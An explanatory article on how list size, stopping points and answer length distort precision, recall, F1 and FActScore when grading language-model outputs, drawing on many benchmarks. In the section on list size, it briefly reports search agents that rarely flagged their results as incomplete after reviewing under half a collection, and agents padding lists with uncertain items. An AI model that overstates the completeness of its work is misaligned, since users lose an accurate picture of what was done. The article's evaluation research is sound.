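# How Answer Length and List Size Distort Factuality Scores for Generated Lists

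## How is a generated list scored for correctness?

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a language model's output is true. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in response to a request. Many requests call for a list, such as the films a director made, the drugs a regulator approved in a given year, or the court opinions that cite a given case. Lists are harder to grade than single names or dates because a list can be partly right and the model determines how many entries it contains. Researchers grade lists with a few standard scores from search engine research, all of which depend on the number of entries as well as their correctness.

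### Precision, recall and F1

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) give a worked example in *ListQA*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 9,045 list questions. The question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award, a South African prize, for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. Four did: *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A model answered with *Wonderlus*, *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Vaselinetjie*. It got three right, but wrongly included *Wonderlus*, which was nominated in 2017 and lost, and left out *Kanarie*.

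Each entry in the model's list is an *item*, which a grader judges separately as right or wrong. The *answer key*, which researchers often call the gold list, is the reference set of correct items, here the four winners. *List size* is the number of distinct items the model gave, also four here.

A generated list can be graded item by item or as a whole. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* that the usual strict grading marks a whole answer wrong for one error. In their example, a model names three of Lionel Messi's teams correctly but gives Spain's national team instead of Argentina's. That answer gets no credit under strict grading, but item-by-item grading gives credit for the three correct teams.

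*Precision* is the share of the listed items that are correct, $c/n$, where $c$ is the number of correct items in the list and $n$ is the list size. *Recall* is the share of the key that the list contains, $c/m$, where $m$ is the number of items in the key. For the films, both are 3/4, but only because the list and the key are the same size.

In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's other example, the model's list is shorter than the answer key. The question asks which of Dua Lipa's works were nominated for the MTV Video Music Award for Best Choreography from 2017 to 2024, and in which years. The key has four entries, and the model gave two, both correct. Precision is therefore 2/2, and recall is 2/4.

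To get a single number, evaluators usually take *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A list with precision 1 and recall 0.01 has an ordinary average of about 0.5 but an F1 of about 0.02, so a system can't get a good F1 from precision or recall alone. The right-hand form follows from substituting $c/n$ and $c/m$ and cancelling. It makes the effect of list size easier to see, because list size appears in the denominator. *EduExplain* (2026), a benchmark for retrieving teaching materials, uses this form directly. The films score 6/8, or 0.75, and the nominations score 4/6, or 0.67.

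Scoring a list requires deciding which items match the answer key. For example, "NE Patriots" should count as "New England Patriots". Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair each given item with at most one key item, choosing the pairing with the most word overlap, and then ask a second language model whether each pair means the same thing. Leftover items count as wrong. On 3,313 items that people had also graded, the F1 from this method had a correlation of 0.965 with the F1 from human grading. Matching can still go wrong, and a key can lack correct answers, but neither problem changes how the scores are calculated.

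### Averaging over many questions

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, and there are two common ways to combine their results. *Micro-averaging* pools the items from all questions and computes each score once. *Macro-averaging* computes the score for each question and then takes the plain average. Here are both methods applied to the two lists above.

| | Correct | Given | In key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
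|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award films | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Dua Lipa nominations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Micro-average | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| Macro-average | | | | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.708 |

The gaps are small because both lists are short. If the model had padded its film answer to twelve titles, with the same three right, its precision on that question would drop to 0.25. Its macro-average would then be (0.25 + 1)/2, or 0.625, and its micro-average would be 5/14, or 0.357. A second model that gives four items for each question and gets two right each time scores 0.5 on either average. The same answers therefore rank the padded model above the second model on macro-averaged precision and below it on micro-averaged precision.

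The reason is that pooling gives larger sets more influence, as *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in AI assistants, notes for its own recall scores. Micro-averaged recall weights each question by the size of its answer key, which the benchmark's makers fixed in advance, while micro-averaged precision weights it by the size of the generated list, which depends on the system being tested.

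Practice varies. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark on curating fruit-fly gene records, reports recall both ways. El Hamdani and colleagues average across kinds of fact, such as awards won or languages spoken, because easy kinds could inflate a pooled score.

Averaging each question's F1 does not generally give the same result as taking the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, as *Dhara Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark for Indian knowledge systems, notes. In the table, the first method gives 0.708 and the second would give 0.729. The gap is much larger in *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), where the best system has average precision of 41.1%, average recall of 36.2% and average F1 of 32.8%. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall would give 38.5%.

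Precision is undefined for an empty list, because it would be 0/0. *QO-Bench* (2026), which tests retrieval of event records, averages precision over non-empty answers only and reports the rate of empty ones separately. *FlyAOC* gives an empty answer zero recall. A system that returns nothing on hard questions is therefore penalized in *FlyAOC*'s recall but not in *QO-Bench*'s average precision.

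### Turning prose into a list

A biography has no list items to count, so evaluators split it into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure. For example, "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist" becomes two facts: Curie was born in Poland, and Curie was a physicist. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

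Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into facts, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then checked each fact against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts, including irrelevant ones. A system's score is the average over its biographies, which is a macro-averaged precision. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, they also built an automatic version. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source implementation, uses the same two steps of splitting and checking.

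The procedure assumes three things: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The third assumption is a strong one. It gives a birthplace the same weight as a minor film credit, so a writer can reduce the share of errors by adding correct but trivial facts.

The score also doesn't measure recall, since nobody has a complete list of facts about a person's life. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer. The three systems they tested differed in both. InstructGPT averaged 26.3 facts per biography, ChatGPT 34.7 and Perplexity AI 40.8. InstructGPT declined 0.5% of requests, ChatGPT 14.2% and Perplexity AI 9.3%, and the score excludes those refusals. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from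 about 16 points to under 8. Later scores such as F1@K add a form of recall by setting a target number of facts.

### Where the list questions come from

The simplest list questions come from a database. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) used Wikidata, the public database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, to generate 56 questions in the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" They took another 55 from Wikipedia's category pages, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films". The answer key for a typical Wikidata question lists about 600 people, far more than a model names. They reported micro-averaged precision and the average numbers of correct and incorrect items, but not recall, which would have been close to zero for every system.

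Amouyal and colleagues built QAMPARI for questions whose answers are spread across many Wikipedia passages, such as which movies Clint Eastwood both produced and directed. Every question has at least five answers, and the 2,000 development and test questions have a mean of 13 and a median of 7. QAMPARI scores systems on precision, recall and F1, averaged over questions, and counts an alias of a correct name as correct. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) reused these questions but replaced plain recall with recall-5, which treats five correct answers as full recall.

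More recent benchmarks test exhaustive search, where an agent (a model that can run searches and code) has to find everything that qualifies. DeepSearchQA (2026) tests this with web research. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) instead uses closed document collections, where every document can be labelled and the full answer key is known. Its ten tasks cover law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. One task is to find every claim that its accompanying evidence refutes. The collections contain roughly 4,700 to 291,000 documents, and about one document in twenty qualifies, so an answer key can contain thousands of items.

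### List size as a confound

A *confound* is a factor that differs between the things being compared and also changes the score, so people can mistake its effect for an effect of the things themselves. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe one in their own results. Models did worse on questions about Africa and Asia than on questions about the Americas, but every question was in English, and sources often document non-English-speaking regions mainly in local languages. The gap therefore combines differences in regional knowledge with differences in English-language coverage, and they decline to attribute it to either one.

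List size can also distort a comparison of systems. A request to "name some politicians" doesn't specify how many to name, so list lengths vary widely between models. Across the six combinations of model and method that Dhuliawala and colleagues ran on the Wikidata questions, the average list length ranged from about 1 item to nearly 10. Instructions narrow the range but don't eliminate it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran told models that every answer had between three and ten items, but the Dua Lipa answer still had two.

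List size therefore affects every score. It is the denominator of precision and part of the denominator of F1. The recall formula doesn't include $n$, but a list can't hold more correct answers than it has items, so recall can't exceed $n/m$. A list of ten names scored against a key of 600 has a recall below 2%, even if all ten are right. FActScore uses the number of atomic facts as $n$.

There is a handy way to see this in published results. Dividing recall by precision cancels the correct items and leaves $n/m$, the size of the list relative to the key. (*QO-Bench* reports this ratio outright, and few others do.) On the refuted-claims task, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 51.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 49.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which looks like a near tie. GPT-6.1-Sol had precision of 48.8% and recall of 55.3%, so its lists were about 1.1 times the size of the key.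 Opus had 34.3% and 85.8%, which makes its lists about 2.5 times the size of the key. (These are averages over ten samples, so the ratios are approximate.)

Their largest task, finding contradicted statements among 290,956 documents, shows how such a difference arises. In one run GPT-6.1-Sol returned 3,260 documents and reached a recall of 17.7%. Opus reached 79.7%, and its precision of 54.9% implies a list of roughly 17,000. Opus had split the collection among smaller helper models, which read far more of the text than GPT-6.1-Sol did. The helpers marked 5,161 documents "uncertain", and Opus added all of them to the list after inspecting 30. Wider reading and a looser rule for inclusion both made the list longer, and precision, recall and F1 can't show how much of the gain in recall came from each.

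## Why does adding items raise recall and lower precision?

A model's *stopping point* is where it stops adding items to its answer to a list question. Moving this point changes precision, recall and F1 even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

### One model, three lists

Suppose the answer key has 10 items and a model, Method A, has 12 candidates. It lists them in order of confidence, highest first. The chance that a candidate is correct falls from 0.95 for the first to 0.15 for the twelfth.

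Adding up the chances gives the number of correct items to expect. A list of the first four should contain 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 = 3.5 correct items on average. Expected precision is therefore 3.5/4, expected recall is 3.5/10, and expected F1 is 7/14. (These averages are exact, because all three scores are proportional to the number of correct items once the list and the key have fixed sizes.)

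| Items given | Chance that the last one is correct | Expected correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| **4** | 0.80 | 3.50 | **0.88** | **0.35** | **0.50** |
| 5 | 0.70 | 4.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 5.30 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
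| **8** | 0.40 | 5.70 | **0.71** | **0.57** | **0.63** |
| 9 | 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 6.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| **12** | 0.15 | 6.60 | **0.55** | **0.66** | **0.60** |

Method A's precision is 0.88 if it stops at 4 items, 0.71 at 8 and 0.55 at 12, while its recall rises from 0.35 to 0.57 to 0.66. F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.63, then falls to 0.60. The model contains the same information in all three cases, but someone who saw only one list might conclude from 4 items that it makes few errors but lacks many of the facts, or from 12 that it is error-prone.

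The twelve chances add up to 6.6, so even the longest list misses 3.4 of the key's items on average. Method A can't recover those items because it has no more candidates to list.

### Marginal and average accuracy

*Marginal accuracy* is the chance that the next item is correct. Call it $p$, and suppose the list so far has $n$ items, of which $c$ are correct on average. With $m$ items in the key, one more item changes recall by

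$$\frac{c+p}{m} - \frac{c}{m} = \frac{p}{m}$$

Adding an item to a list doesn't remove the correct items already there, so recall can never fall. *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* (Buckland and Gey, 1994) makes the same point about document search, where documents stay retrieved as the search continues.

The same item changes precision by

$$\frac{c+p}{n+1} - \frac{c}{n} = \frac{p - c/n}{n+1}$$

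Adding an item raises precision if its chance of being correct, $p$, is above $c/n$, the average accuracy so far, and lowers precision if $p$ is below it. Method A's fifth item has a 0.70 chance of being correct, but it still lowers precision from 0.875 to 0.84 because the first four items were more accurate on average.

An item can also be better than the one before it and still lower precision. If Method A had a ninth candidate with a 0.65 chance of being correct, compared with 0.40 for the eighth, precision would fall from 0.713 to 0.706. Because of the division by $n+1$, the same mistake lowers precision more in a short list. Adding an item that is certainly wrong would lower precision by 0.175 for Method A's four-item list but by only 0.04 for its 12-item list.

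Researchers saw this pattern in tests of library search systems in the early 1960s. Cleverdon (1972), in *On the Inverse Relationship of Recall and Precision*, recalls that the proposition met strong opposition and that he had to modify his first, simple version. The revised version applies to a single system that runs its searches in order of decreasing expected precision, with results averaged over many searches. The formula above gives no decline in precision without the right ordering.

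The guarantee about recall also holds only if the longer list contains everything in the shorter one. *High Recall Data-to-text Generation with Progressive Edit* (2022), a paper on turning table entries into sentences, reports that picking the longest of several sentences generated by a model lowered recall. Recall fell because the longest candidate was a different sentence, not an extension of the usual one.

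### What decides where a model stops

The same paper also lengthened outputs directly. A language model stops when it produces a special end marker, and the paper set the probability of that marker to zero until the output reached a minimum length. Recall rose, but precision dropped so sharply that F1 fell steadily.

Even the order of answers in a prompt's examples can affect how many items a model lists. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 five worked examples before each list question and varied the order of the answers in those examples. With alphabetical order, the model gave about 1.5 more answers on average than with random order. On QAMPARI's test questions, its recall rose from 10.9% to 11.8% and its precision fell from 25.2% to 23.5%. Alphabetical order contains no information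 about which films or people belong in an answer, so it seems to have changed when the model stopped listing, with little change in what the model knew.

On the development questions of QUEST, another list benchmark, alphabetical examples lowered precision from 23.9% to 20.5% and recall from 17.9% to 17.6%. Recall can't fall if a model only adds items, so the examples must also have changed which answers the model gave.

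An agent must decide when to stop searching and which candidates to include. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) treats deciding when to stop as a separate skill. An agent has to distinguish an item it hasn't found yet from one that doesn't exist, and nothing on the open web indicates that a search is complete. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the airport data it needed, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had the same problem but tried other sources and got a partly correct answer.

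An agent can also *over-list*, adding low-confidence items to catch more correct ones. Gupta and colleagues call this hedging, and they count a response as hedging if it contains every correct answer plus at least one wrong one. By that definition, 10.3% of the Gemini agent's responses were hedging, but the count doesn't distinguish low-confidence guesses from confident mistakes. In one of their examples, a list of planets includes Pluto, which a model might add as a hedge or because it misclassifies it as a planet.

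Models from different developers differ in when they stop searching. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on questions that require finding particular scientific papers. GPT-5.3 codex submitted its answer immediately after reaching the target papers on 47% of questions with one target and 67% of those with two. Five other models, including Gemini-3 Flash and DeepSeek-reasoner, kept reading after finding a single target on 61% to 89% of questions. These differences followed model families more than overall strength, so a comparison between two families may also reflect when their models stop searching.

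### The precision-recall curve

One method can produce many lists, so describing it more fully requires all of them. The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall after the first item, the second, and so on, with each list as one point. Method A's curve falls from precision 0.95 at recall 0.10 to precision 0.55 at recall 0.66.

Real curves are less smooth because each item is either right or wrong. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains that a wrong item lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while a right one raises both, which gives the curve a saw-tooth shape. (If precision is already perfect, a right item leaves it unchanged.) To smooth the curve, evaluators often use *interpolated precision*, the highest precision at a given level of recall or any higher one. The rationale is that a reader would be willing to look at a few more results if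 the larger set had a higher share of right items.

Buckland and Gey worked out the possible shapes of the precision-recall curve, using a collection of 1,000 documents of which 100 are relevant. A perfect search finds all 100 first, so its precision stays at 1 until recall is complete and then declines towards 0.1. A random search has precision of about 0.1 throughout. Any search that does consistently better than random has a downward-sloping curve, because finding relevant documents early leaves fewer to find later.

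Two systems can therefore have similar F1 scores with very different precision and recall, as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did on the refuted-claims task. Amouyal and colleagues found a similar near tie on QAMPARI between two systems that used the same search method. One read up to 200 passages separately and pooled the answers, for recall of 47.9%, precision of 28.2% and F1 of 30.5%. The other read 50 passages together and wrote a single list, for recall of 26.9%, precision of 37.7% and F1 of 29.7%. Amouyal and colleagues use such numbers to describe systems as recall-oriented or precision-oriented. But each result is only one point on a system's precision-recall curve, so the pooling system might beat the other at every list size or only at long ones.

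Averaging scores over questions can make it even harder to see where a system stops each list. NIST's *Unranked Recall/Precision*, a slide from the US standards institute that runs search evaluations, describes a hypothetical system that can tell easy queries from hard ones. It returns one document for each easy query and 20,000 for each hard one. The easy queries get precision near 1 and recall near 0, and the hard ones get precision near 0 and recall near 1. Both averages come out at a respectable 0.5, even though no user would want any of the lists.

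### A better method with a lower score

Method B answers the same question with four items. Their chances of being correct are 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88, so each is more likely to be correct than Method A's item at the same rank.

| | Items | Expected correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 | 3.50 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 4 | 3.73 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
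| Method A | 8 | 5.70 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Method B has higher precision, recall and F1 than Method A when both give four items. If Method A gives eight instead, it has higher recall and F1 than Method B, and only its precision is lower. A benchmark that orders methods by F1 would put Method A first, although Method B was more accurate at every rank that both lists reach.

We can't conclude that Method B is better overall, because we have seen only its first four items. To match Method A's 5.7 correct answers at eight items, Method B would need 1.97 more from its next four, an average chance of 0.49 that each is correct. Method A's items at ranks five to eight average 0.55, so Method B could be somewhat worse there and still tie. Method B's F1 at eight items would be 0.81 if its next four items were all as good as its fourth, and 0.41 if they were all wrong.

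We can't tell from a four-item answer whether Method B had a cautious stopping rule and more good candidates to list, or had no good candidates left. Cutting Method A's list to four items makes the comparison fair at that size, but we would need a longer list from Method B to see how it does at eight.

### When adding items costs no precision

The trade-off depends on added items being less accurate, on average, than those already listed. One way this can fail is bad ordering. If Method A gave its 12 candidates in reverse, least likely first, precision would rise from 0.23 after four items to 0.39 after eight and 0.55 after twelve, while recall would rise from 0.09 to 0.31 to 0.66. Buckland and Gey call the extreme version "perverse retrieval", in which every irrelevant document comes before the first relevant one. With random ordering, expected precision would stay at 0.55 regardless of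 length.

Language models order the answers in a list better than chance but imperfectly. Lee and colleagues checked neighbouring pairs of answers in Llama 2's lists and found that, when the examples in the prompt had no particular order, the answer the model was more likely to produce came first in 60% to 66% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The tendency persisted even when the examples put the least confident answers first. So a real list probably has some strong items after weaker ones, and a few extra items may raise precision on a particular question even if precision declines on average.

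A system can also stop while it is still confident. Suppose a model has eight candidates, each with a 0.90 chance of being correct. If it stops after four, its recall is 0.36. Giving all eight would double recall to 0.72 and leave precision at 0.90, so stopping early has no benefit here. *HALT* (2026) looked for premature stopping in a 7-billion-parameter search agent, using a separate model to check whether the agent had evidence for every part of the question. On three question sets, 51%, 64% and 79% of the agent's stops came before the evidence was complete. The agent often stopped too soon, but because these questions have single answers, the results don't measure how accurate further list items would have been.

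In exhaustive document search, if an agent reads documents in no particular order and judges each with the same care, the items it adds late are as accurate as the early ones. Reading twice as many documents then roughly doubles recall at the same precision. Zhang and colleagues found that their two OpenAI agents processed only 6% to 8% as much text as the collections contained, relying on text patterns to pick out documents. The agents' average recall was 80% and 84.3% on samples containing a tenth of each collection, and fell to 48.4% and 53.1% as the collections grew. They rarely said that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the documents. They may have missed many documents that they would have judged correctly, though documents that don't match a text pattern could be harder to judge.

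Finally, new evidence can change the odds that a candidate is correct. Method A's curve assumes a fixed set of candidates with fixed odds. A search that confirms some candidates, rules out others and finds missing ones produces a different curve, on which a longer list can have both higher recall and higher precision. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave models the Wikipedia page behind each question and kept the list instructions the same. F1 rose from 34.6% to 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 16.0% to 80.5% for Gemma 4 31B. In the 12-candidate example, F1 varies by only 0.13 as the stopping point moves from 4 to 12 items. They attribute the gains to knowledge the models had been missing, and the size of the gains under the same instructions supports that explanation.

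Organizing the search better can have a similar but smaller effect. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a team of agents that tracks which cells of a table are still empty and directs the search towards them. On the WideSearch benchmark, it had the highest item-level recall (79.7%) and precision (83.9%) of the systems tested. Most of its gain over earlier systems was in recall.

However, more searching doesn't guarantee more evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on questions that some answered correctly and others didn't. The correct agents made 14 fewer search calls on average, yet their recall of the needed evidence was 54 percentage points higher. Agents tend to keep searching when they can't find something, so the number of searches is a poor indicator of whether a system has moved to a better curve.

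As a remedy, Buckland and Gey proposed a broad first search for high recall, followed by a more discriminating search within its results. If the second search orders the documents better, it can improve both precision and recall. Taking more documents from the new ordering still raises recall and lowers precision, however. The better search puts more of the relevant documents near the top, so fewer are left for later, and documents added near the end of the set are less likely to be relevant than under the search it replaced.

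## Do language models become less accurate as their answers get longer?

The example of Method A assumes that later candidates in a list are less likely to be correct. When real models write biographies and encyclopedia-style descriptions, their accuracy does fall by a few percentage points as the text gets longer, over the range that researchers have tested, but there is much less evidence about lists.

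To measure how length itself affects accuracy, researchers need to keep the questions the same and change only how much the model writes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a paper on detecting false answers, found that a Mistral model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. This kind of comparison doesn't show whether length causes errors, because an obscure question could make a model both write more and make mistakes. A shorter answer to that question might be no more accurate.

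### Varying only the requested length

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran this experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore tests and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the Crab Nebula and the Boston Tea Party. Within each task, the prompts differed only in the subject and the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker then split each answer into atomic facts and searched for support for each one on Wikipedia and, if it found none there, in Google results.

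For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These figures are averages over whole answers, so they understate how much less accurate the added text is. Suppose that the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, and that a 500-word biography repeats the facts of the 100-word one and adds new ones. The accuracy of the added text is then

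$$\frac{5 \times 90.5 - 94.5}{4} = 89.5\%$$

The same calculation gives 96.6% for the other subjects. The 200-word result lets us split the added text into two parts. The table assumes 20 facts per 100 words, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Words requested | Precision | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Accuracy of text added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.5% | 18.9 | 1.1 | |
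| 200 | 92.2% | 36.9 | 3.1 | 89.9% |
| 500 | 90.5% | 90.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

On these assumptions, almost all of the drop in marginal accuracy comes right after the first 100 words. The text added between 200 and 500 words is about as accurate as the text added between 100 and 200. Average precision keeps falling mainly because the more accurate opening makes up a shrinking share of the answer.

The number of correct facts also grows with length. In the table, the 500-word biography has about 72 more correct facts than the 100-word one (about 4.8 times as many) and about 8 more errors (about 8.6 times as many). A reader who wants to know a lot about the person might well prefer the longer version, even though its precision is lower.

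The estimate is rough because a model given a higher word limit writes a new answer instead of extending the short one. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, dated the start of his term as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to February 2010. The 200-word version dated his appointment to 2009, which Zhao and colleagues count as an error. Some of the extra errors may therefore be in material that the short answer also covered, in which case the added material would be more than 89.5% accurate.

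### Why does precision fall?

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, all on biographies.

**Error propagation.** An early mistake might lead a model into later ones, since it writes each word on the basis of everything before it. To look for this, they marked each fact in an answer as 0 if supported and 1 if not, then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to occur a given number of facts apart:

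$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

Here $d_1$ is the first fact's mark minus the share of the answer's facts that are wrong, $d_2$ is the same for the second fact, and so on. $N$ is the number of facts, and the lag $k$ is the distance between the two facts being compared. If mistakes kept producing more mistakes, $r_k$ would stay positive at large lags. For GPT-4o, $r_k$ was about 0.1 at lag one and close to zero from lag two to lag eight. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B had the same pattern, with lag-one values of about 0.10 and 0.18.

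Even the lag-one value may overstate how much errors propagate. Neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence, so if a model names the wrong film, the facts about the actor's role and the film's release date may both be wrong without either error causing the other.

They also planted errors directly. They took the first sentence of each biography, altered details in it, and had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the altered version. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The alterations lowered the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence's precision barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision over everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. (The continuations from altered sentences also had slightly fewer facts, 58.6 on average compared with 60.4.)

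This is good evidence that small early errors do little harm, but a test with bigger errors would be more convincing. Most facts in the altered sentences were still correct, and little else in a biography depends on an exact date of birth. A wrong profession, or confusion with someone of the same name, could cause errors much further into the text.

Models sometimes repeat their own mistakes later in a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, GPT-5.2 repeated 20% of the incorrect references from its first answers (34 of 166) in later turns. The rate was about 5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Repeats like these wouldn't lower the precision of a single list, because list size counts only distinct items.

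**Long context.** A model might also lose accuracy because it has more preceding text to take into account. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two-part biographies, with 100 to 500 words on the person's early life or personal life followed by a 200-word "Career" section. They graded only the career section and found that, at these lengths, the amount of earlier text made essentially no difference to its precision. Precision went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life text grew from about 100 to 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% as the personal-life text grew from about 150 to 450.

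**Exhaustion of reliable facts.** The remaining explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first and relies on less certain ones when it must write more. A test of this compared two conditions, each with two 400-word answers from GPT-4o. In the first, one answer covered a single topic, such as early life, and the other covered a different one, such as career. In the second, both answers gave 200 words to each topic, but in opposite orders. The test then pooled the facts from the two answers in each condition.

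For every pair of topics, answers that covered both had higher precision than single-topic answers, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.27%, compared with 86.02% for single-topic answers. For early life and personal life, it was 85.35%, compared with 82.49%.

Every answer is about 400 words long and both conditions give each topic equal space, so neither total length nor the choice of topics can explain the gap. The results agree with those of the long-context test, and together they suggest that precision depends on how much the model writes about one topic rather than how much it writes overall.

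It's less clear that the model is running out of knowledge. The two answers in the two-topic condition probably share many facts, since only the order of the topics changed. The experiment therefore mostly compares a 200-word account of a topic with a 400-word one. The longer account could be less accurate because the model pads it with guesses when it could still provide reliable facts. The published record may also run out before the model's knowledge does. Little is written about many people's early lives, and the checker would count a true but undocumented detail as wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly observe how the model uses its knowledge.

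Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, turned each claim in ChatGPT's biographies into a question and asked ChatGPT whether its original answer was right. When they added "None of the above" as an option, ChatGPT withdrew many correct claims, especially ones from later in the biography. This fits the exhaustion explanation, since ChatGPT seems to have been less sure of its later facts even when they were true. The results from two stronger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, support it less. Both judged their own claims about equally well at every position, although their later text contained more unsupported claims.

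### Are later facts less accurate?

Before anyone varied the requested length, Min and colleagues found in the original FActScore tests that later facts in an answer had significantly lower precision for all three systems. They suggested that this happened partly because of error propagation and partly because biographies begin with facts, such as nationality and profession, that appear often in training data. The second suggestion is close to the exhaustion explanation, and it also fits the sharp drop after the first 100 words in GPT-4o's biographies.

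Tu and colleagues found the same decline in GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Giving models retrieved documents made their text more accurate overall but didn't remove the decline. Two Mistral AI models, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, had almost level precision throughout their answers. They still made more unsupported claims towards the end, so the later parts must have contained more claims in total.

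Summaries are a useful comparison because the source document gives the model the facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part, from 0 to 1. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), the first part scored 0.76 and the last 0.61. For sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the last part scored 0.033 to 0.118 below the average of the first four, and the gap was smallest for the shortest sources. Mistral 7B was again an exception, often scoring lowest at the start.

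Running out of remembered facts can't easily explain this drop, since Llama could have copied more from the document. It may have run out of main points and moved on to details that are easier to get wrong, but the accuracy of people's summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, so summaries don't always get worse late on. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models rely too heavily on their own earlier text. Llama gave its final sentence nearly four times as much attention (a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input) as its first or middle sentences, while Mistral treated the three about equally. This evidence is only a correlation between attention and errors in two models.

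Still, it's a reason not to extend the long-context result too far. Summaries in this experiment could run to 30% of the source, or about 2,400 tokens, while the GPT-4o test had at most about 450 words before the graded section. Having the model summarize the document in chunks and then merge the results shrank the gap between the last part and the average of the first four from 10.3 points to 2.0.

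The findings on image descriptions are mixed too. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhou, Cui and colleagues that found no more hallucinations in longer descriptions. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) studied where false details appear in a model's description of a picture. Cropping the picture to about a third of its area made the errors appear earlier, and so did a prompt that described the picture in two sentences and asked for other details. The paper treats this as evidence that length alone doesn't cause the errors. That seems right, but the exhaustion explanation predicts the same results, because a cropped picture has less to describe and a prompt that already covers the main contents leaves the model with fewer easy things to add.

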